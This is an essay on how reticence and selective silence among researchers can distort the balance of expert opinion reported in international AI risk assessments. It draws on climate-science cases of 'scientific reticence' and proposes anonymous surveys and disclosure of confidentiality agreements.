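Suppose that 400 of a field's 1,000 researchers are concerned about catastrophic risk, and that 10 per cent of the concerned researchers and 30 per cent of the unconcerned ones say what they think. Then 40 concerned and 180 unconcerned researchers speak, and an assessor who counts only speakers finds that 18 per cent are concerned. If the two rates were swapped, 120 concerned and 60 unconcerned researchers would speak, and the assessor would find that 67 per cent are concerned. In both cases the true share is 40 per cent.

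Silence does not distort the share of speakers who are concerned if it is equally common among concerned and unconcerned researchers. Fear of ridicule keeps some concerned researchers quiet. Some unconcerned researchers stay quiet because they fear seeming careless to worried colleagues, or because they have little interest in writing about a catastrophe they don't expect.

To infer the concerned share of the whole field from the speakers, an assessor needs the ratio of *a* to *b*. If *s* is the concerned share among speakers and *r* is *a* divided by *b*, then *p* = *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)). The table applies this formula to two observed values of *s*.

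| How often concerned researchers speak, compared with unconcerned ones | True share if 18% of speakers are concerned | True share if 60% of speakers are concerned |
|---|---|---|
| A third as often | 40% | 82% |
| Half as often | 31% | 75% |
| Equally often | 18% | 60% |
| Twice as often | 10% | 43% |
| Three times as often | 7% | 33% |

Nobody appears to have measured this ratio for AI researchers, because no survey has matched their private beliefs to their public statements.

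Opinion is filtered more than once before it reaches an assessment's final text, and the effects multiply. Suppose concerned researchers are half as likely as unconcerned ones to publish their view, and a published warning is half as likely as a published reassurance to be included in the final text. A concerned researcher's view is then a quarter as likely to be included as an unconcerned one's, so a field in which 40 per cent are concerned appears to be about 14 per cent concerned. A later step can also have the opposite effect, for example if the organisers recruit authors who are known for worrying.

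The formula also assumes that people who speak say what they think. If half of the 40 concerned speakers in the first example soften their language so much that the assessor counts them as unconcerned, the apparent share falls from 18 to 9 per cent.

### Who writes the two international assessments

Governments now have two international assessments of AI. World leaders commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and its first two editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. In August 2025, the United Nations created a separate 40-member body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa.

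More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition of the safety report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most were at universities and research institutes, and none of the listed writers gave a frontier AI company as an affiliation. This protects the text from the companies' influence, but it also leaves out their researchers.

The UN panel's members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel*, 2026). Membership is balanced by region, and only four of the 40 members are listed under the United States or China, where companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

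Organisers who look for experts on losing control of AI will find people who have written about it. They will miss researchers who have worried about it for years without publishing, and sceptics who never thought it worth a paper. How these omissions affect the balance of views depends on which group is larger, and organisers cannot tell that from a list of authors.

Because Bengio is prominent for warning about catastrophe, sceptics have a reason to suspect that the 2026 report leans towards concern. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share his worry, but also Thomas Dietterich, who read the AI Impacts questions about extinction and declined to answer them. Bengio and two of his senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN panel, and the panel cites the safety report. If both documents reach the same conclusion, a government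 should not count it as two independent findings.

### What the authors can read and who comments

Both assessments summarise existing research, so they depend on what researchers and their employers choose to publish. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers keep much of the information about their products private. The two OpenAI employees' warning about poor monitoring of new models stayed inside the company for months. It became public only in late September 2026, too late for the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which was published at the start of July.

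An assessment can draw on published work no matter what later happens to the people who wrote it. The UN panel cites a 2025 paper on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models, whose first two authors were Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI fired both in October 2026. The panel could read their published argument, but not any worries they had shared only with colleagues.

Surveys and forecasts can add unpublished views to an assessment. The 2026 safety report draws on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Forecasters can give a number without defending it under their own name. However, people who decline to take part are still missing, so a panel that quotes a survey is reporting only the views of those who responded.

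Reviewers then comment on the drafts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated representatives to advise on the safety report. Its writers also thank 18 industry organisations for reviewing it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The writers had "full discretion" over the content and incorporated comments "where appropriate", so companies could argue for changes but not impose them.

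The list of industry reviewers names companies rather than people. If a company's lawyers or managers approve its comments, the review omits the views of employees who disagree with them. But a review can also reveal hidden concern, because an employee may tell the writers in confidence what she would not tell a newspaper. Neither effect is documented. Some informal reviewers commented under their own names, including Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI partly because he found its limits on publishing too strict.

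The UN panel had less time for outside comment. Its members wrote their first report within about three months, in a three-day meeting and more than 60 virtual ones, and they describe it as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. All the members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, but that promise does not release a member who has worked at an AI company from a confidentiality agreement.

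Some gaps in an assessment come from its remit, not from anyone's reluctance to speak. The General Assembly barred the UN panel from covering military uses of AI, and the safety report's writers narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", leaving out subjects such as bias and copyright that the 2025 edition had covered. A reader would be wrong to take either gap, or a colleague's silence, as a sign of a lack of concern.

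### How the two assessments describe disagreement

The members of the UN panel call their findings "a broad consensus" and add that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". The safety report, by contrast, is a synthesis of research that "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair" or of any other contributor. A government cannot learn from either statement how many experts accept a particular sentence.

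On the most disputed risk, Bengio and colleagues write that "expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly". Some experts find it plausible that loss of control could end in human extinction, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues give more information than a count of opinions would by tracing the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it.

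But "some" and "others" could describe almost any split in the field. The 2025 edition described three groups of experts: those who thought loss of control implausible, those who thought it likely, and those who thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. The key points of the 2026 edition describe only those who think it implausible and those who think it likely enough to merit attention. The change may only reflect tidier drafting, and a reader cannot tell whether any experts moved from one group to another.

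The writers cite six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that it is not. They chose these works to illustrate the debate, not to measure it. Anyone who treated them as a poll would put the share who think extinction is plausible at 60 per cent. Even then, if either side could be speaking up to three times as often as the other, the true share could be from 33 to 82 per cent, as the table above shows.

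The UN panel writes that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". This wording, like the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, is easy to accept and hides how much the people who accept it disagree.

The wording can stray even further from what the drafters think if they misjudge each other. Suppose every member of a drafting group privately thinks a disaster has a 10 per cent chance, but believes the others put it at 1 per cent. Each proposes a phrase she expects the others to accept, such as "a remote possibility". Everyone agrees to it, and each takes the quick agreement as proof that she was right about her colleagues. There is no evidence that this happened in either AI assessment. Catastrophic risk appears plainly in both, so silence has not removed the subject from what governments read, but we don't know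 whether it has changed the apparent balance of opinion.

### Hansen's missing glaciologists

Climate scientists have argued about the same problem for longer, and they can compare some of their old projections with what happened. James Hansen, then a climate scientist at NASA, recalled in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) how he testified as an expert witness in a case that carmakers brought against California's air-quality regulator. He said that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer demanded that he name one glaciologist who publicly agreed.

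Hansen could not immediately think of one, though he had sensed deep concern in his conversations and emails with the relevant scientists. The lawyer was judging how many scientists were concerned by how many had spoken up. Hansen thought most had kept quiet out of "scientific reticence", and he suggested several causes. Journals more readily accepted papers that did not "push too far". In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer had warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, and Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative. After Hansen published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his research.

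Hansen admitted that he could not see how to prove that the reticence existed. Like Russell's account of privately worried AI researchers, his impression may have come mostly from people who shared his concern. Scientists could also be deeply concerned about the ice without expecting the sea to rise by more than a metre. Hansen's own view was more extreme. He offered an example in which the ice sheets' contribution doubled every ten years and raised the sea by about five metres this century, though he conceded that he could not prove the doubling time. Some of the scientists who did not support him in public may simply have disagreed with him. According to BioEd Online, others were uncomfortable with what they saw as his impatience with scientific caution.

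### Erring on the side of least drama

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint and so demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They believed that scientists' errors ran mostly towards too little alarm, whereas a wish to avoid being wrong would produce errors in both directions.

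Brysse and colleagues supported this by comparing projections with measurements. In 2001, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. From 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year, more than 50 per cent faster. However, temperatures stayed within the projected range, and an analysis by Roger Pielke Jr., which Brysse and colleagues discuss, found that the IPCC's first report had projected more warming and more sea-level rise than later occurred.

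Scientists may sincerely believe a projection that turns out too low, so the error does not show that they privately expected something worse. Interviews that Brysse and colleagues conducted between 2008 and 2011 are more direct evidence of private views. Jonathan Shanklin, who had helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses about climate change "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, a contributing author to two IPCC reports, said that every report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. He thought colleagues had become more cautious after seeing industry vilify Ben Santer, the lead author of a chapter that attributed global warming to human activity.

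These are two men's impressions of what other people thought, and neither man gave a private estimate to compare with a published one. Their accounts do describe self-censorship as contributors to an assessment might see it, and nothing comparable seems to have been published about contributors to the AI assessments.

Brysse and colleagues also describe an episode that could have taught scientists to hold back. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of causing panic, and a spokesman said it would not put out another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for being too undramatic. When scientists are punished much more for overstating a danger than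 for understating it, they learn to be more careful about overstating it.

### The ice sheets in the 2007 report

The treatment of ice sheets in the IPCC's 2007 report is the most closely studied case. In 2001 the IPCC had judged it very unlikely that rapid changes in the flow of ice would speed up sea-level rise this century. Then researchers observed glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica accelerating in ways their computer models had not predicted. The IPCC acknowledged in 2007 that the models lacked some of the processes responsible, so future changes could be larger than projected.

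Brysse and colleagues describe four options the authors had. They could use the existing models and warn readers about their flaws. They could present a range of simpler estimates, though the papers containing these were only just appearing. They could call their figures a probable lower limit. Or they could calculate what they understood well, such as the expansion of warming seawater, and assume that ice flow would continue at roughly its recent rate. They chose the last option and projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century.

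The authors disclosed the omission, listing the missing ice models as a key uncertainty in the IPCC report. Their summary added that the upper figures would increase by 10 to 20 centimetres if ice flow grew in step with temperature, and that they could not exclude larger values. Another part of the report found "no generally agreed basis for projection" but cited the last warm period between ice ages, when polar temperatures were 3 to 5°C higher than today and melting in Greenland and possibly West Antarctica had helped raise the sea by 4 to 6 metres.

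Many readers still remembered only the range. Hansen complained that the media reported "reduced" projections of sea-level rise. The scientists had become less certain about the ice, but the published number looked more reassuring because they had left out the part they could not calculate.

This choice has a good explanation that does not involve fear. In *Antarctica and the IPCC*, van den Broeke wrote that the authors thought too little was known about the subject to include it. Several authors told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had. It is honest to leave a number blank when nobody knows it, as long as readers notice the blank.

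In *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) traced the lack of a West Antarctic Ice Sheet projection in the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report partly to how the IPCC chose its authors and how they worked together in their writing groups. Other authors might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. This is a reason to ask authors for their individual estimates, but it does not show that any of them hid one.

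### The case against scientific reticence

In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) called the evidence that scientists err on the side of least drama "weak tea". He thought the examples showed a preference for what scientists could calculate over what they could only describe. He also said he had criticised colleagues who made dramatic predictions with little support, such as the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice, because the physics was poor, not because he disliked drama.

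Schmidt also argued that the idea that scientists are hiding their alarm is hard to disprove, because reticent scientists will not admit to being reticent. It also lets people dismiss any expert who rejects an exciting prediction by claiming that she must privately believe it. Both points apply directly to AI.

A commenter signing as "stefan" accepted most of this but defended the idea that scientists are reticent. He said that scientists who made dramatic predictions were exceptions, and that they risked ridicule from colleagues and public attacks. He added that writing by consensus plausibly favours the "lowest common denominator" on which many scientists can agree. If ten authors hold ten different views of the worst case, for example, and the text may include only what all of them accept, the most extreme views will drop out even if everyone argues openly and without fear.

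Later research has not always supported the more alarming view. In 2024 scientists at Dartmouth College and elsewhere used detailed models to test a severe IPCC scenario in which Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier collapses rapidly, and found such a collapse highly unlikely this century (SciTechDaily, *Rethinking the “Doomsday Glacier”*, 2024). So the IPCC had published a scenario that these scientists considered too dramatic. When Wynes and colleagues surveyed IPCC authors in 2022, the authors correctly guessed how much future warming their colleagues expected, which suggests there was little pluralistic ignorance on that subject.

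The climate debate offers the clearest support for the modest conclusion that assessors who report only what they can calculate will understate any danger they cannot calculate, whatever they privately believe. Nobody can calculate the probability that people will lose control of AI, so this rule would remove the risk from an AI assessment. Both AI assessments avoided that by describing the risk in words.

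The evidence that fear made climate reports milder is weaker, and any such bias may not run in the same direction in AI. The scientists whom Brysse and colleagues studied faced attacks mainly for being alarmist, while AI researchers face pressure from both sides.

### Asking authors and staff in private

An assessment panel could measure its members' opinions before it starts to write. Someone outside the panel would ask each member for the probability of a few precisely worded outcomes, then ask again once a draft existed. If the median private answer was 10 per cent and the panel had called the danger remote in its draft, it would have to change the wording or explain it. On a panel of 40, an unusual answer might identify the person who gave it, so the organisers should publish summary figures instead of every answer.

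This would reveal softening within the panel, but it could not correct for how the organisers chose its members. That would require answers from outside the panel, above all from an independent survey that pools answers from staff at several frontier AI companies. The survey's organisers should publish how many people they invited and how many replied. Staff would still have to trust the survey, and the 2026 dismissals at OpenAI give some of them a reason not to.

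The same questionnaire could ask panel members to guess their colleagues' median answer. If the guesses were far off, the organisers could show everyone the true figures before the panel discussed wording. In the drafting group described earlier, where every member privately said 10 per cent but expected the others to say 1 per cent, this would remove the reason for calling disaster a remote possibility. Accurate guesses would show that members were not misjudging each other's views, although they might still be softening the text together to keep governments on their side.

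### Reporting the spread and the limits on speech

Authors who have experts' probability estimates should publish how widely they vary. A panel of 40 in which everyone puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent has about the same average as one in which half say 0.1 per cent and half say 10 per cent. The first panel agrees, while the second contains two camps that would probably recommend different policies. "Experts disagree" is true of the second panel, but it would also be true of a panel with 39 sceptics and one worried member.

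Numerical estimates can make people seem to know more than they do. Many respondents to the AI Impacts surveys may have had no settled estimate, and the same may be true of a panel's members. The questionnaire should therefore let members answer that they have no view, and the report should state how many gave that answer. It should still explain why experts disagree, as the safety report does, because a government cannot judge a 10 per cent estimate without knowing the reasoning behind it.

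Disclosure would help where employers limit what people can say. Authors and reviewers could declare whether they have signed a confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement with an AI company, hold equity in one, or need an employer's approval before commenting. They should also declare funding from donors who favour a particular view of the risk, since a grant can discourage people from questioning that view. Some agreements forbid people to mention them, as OpenAI's did until 2024, so the disclosure form needs an option such as "I cannot answer this question".

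When company employees review a draft assessment, the writers could publish each comment with their reply and state whether the reviewer was speaking for the company or personally. This would expose pressure to tone down a warning. It would also discourage employees from telling the writers something in confidence, so the writers would need a separate private channel.

A declaration of this kind shows only that someone is not entirely free to speak. She may be hiding concern, or she may be optimistic about the risks and bound by a strict contract.

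### Whether assessors could assume any hidden opinion they like

The strongest reason not to correct for unspoken views is that assessors could choose assumptions to get the result they want. If 18 per cent of the researchers who speak publicly are concerned, an assessor can put the true figure at 40 per cent by assuming that concerned researchers speak a third as often as the rest. A sceptic can put it at 7 per cent by assuming that they speak three times as often. With more extreme assumptions, either could reach almost any figure, and no public statement could prove them wrong.

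This is a good objection to guessing the ratio of *a* to *b*, which assessors should not do. They can instead calculate the range of possible shares. In the example of 1,000 researchers, 40 voiced concern, 180 voiced the opposite view and 780 said nothing. The concerned share must lie between 4 per cent, if none of the silent researchers is concerned, and 82 per cent, if all of them are. This range favours neither side, and its width shows how little can be learned from public statements alone.

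Assessors can then narrow the range by surveying the silent researchers. Suppose they draw 100 of the 780 at random, all 100 answer anonymously, and 46 are concerned. At that rate, about 359 of the silent researchers are concerned. Adding the 40 who spoke brings the total to 399 out of 1,000, or 40 per cent, with a margin of error of about 7 points. This estimate assumes that people answered honestly, but it requires no assumption about how much more often one side speaks.

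To keep their own opinions out of the result, assessors should publish their questions and method of calculation before they collect any answers, and apply the same procedure to hidden doubt as to hidden concern. If half of the 100 people surveyed refuse to reply, the range widens again, and the assessment should report the wider range. If a company's entire staff declines to take part, the assessment should describe their opinion as unknown and not count them as either worried or unworried.
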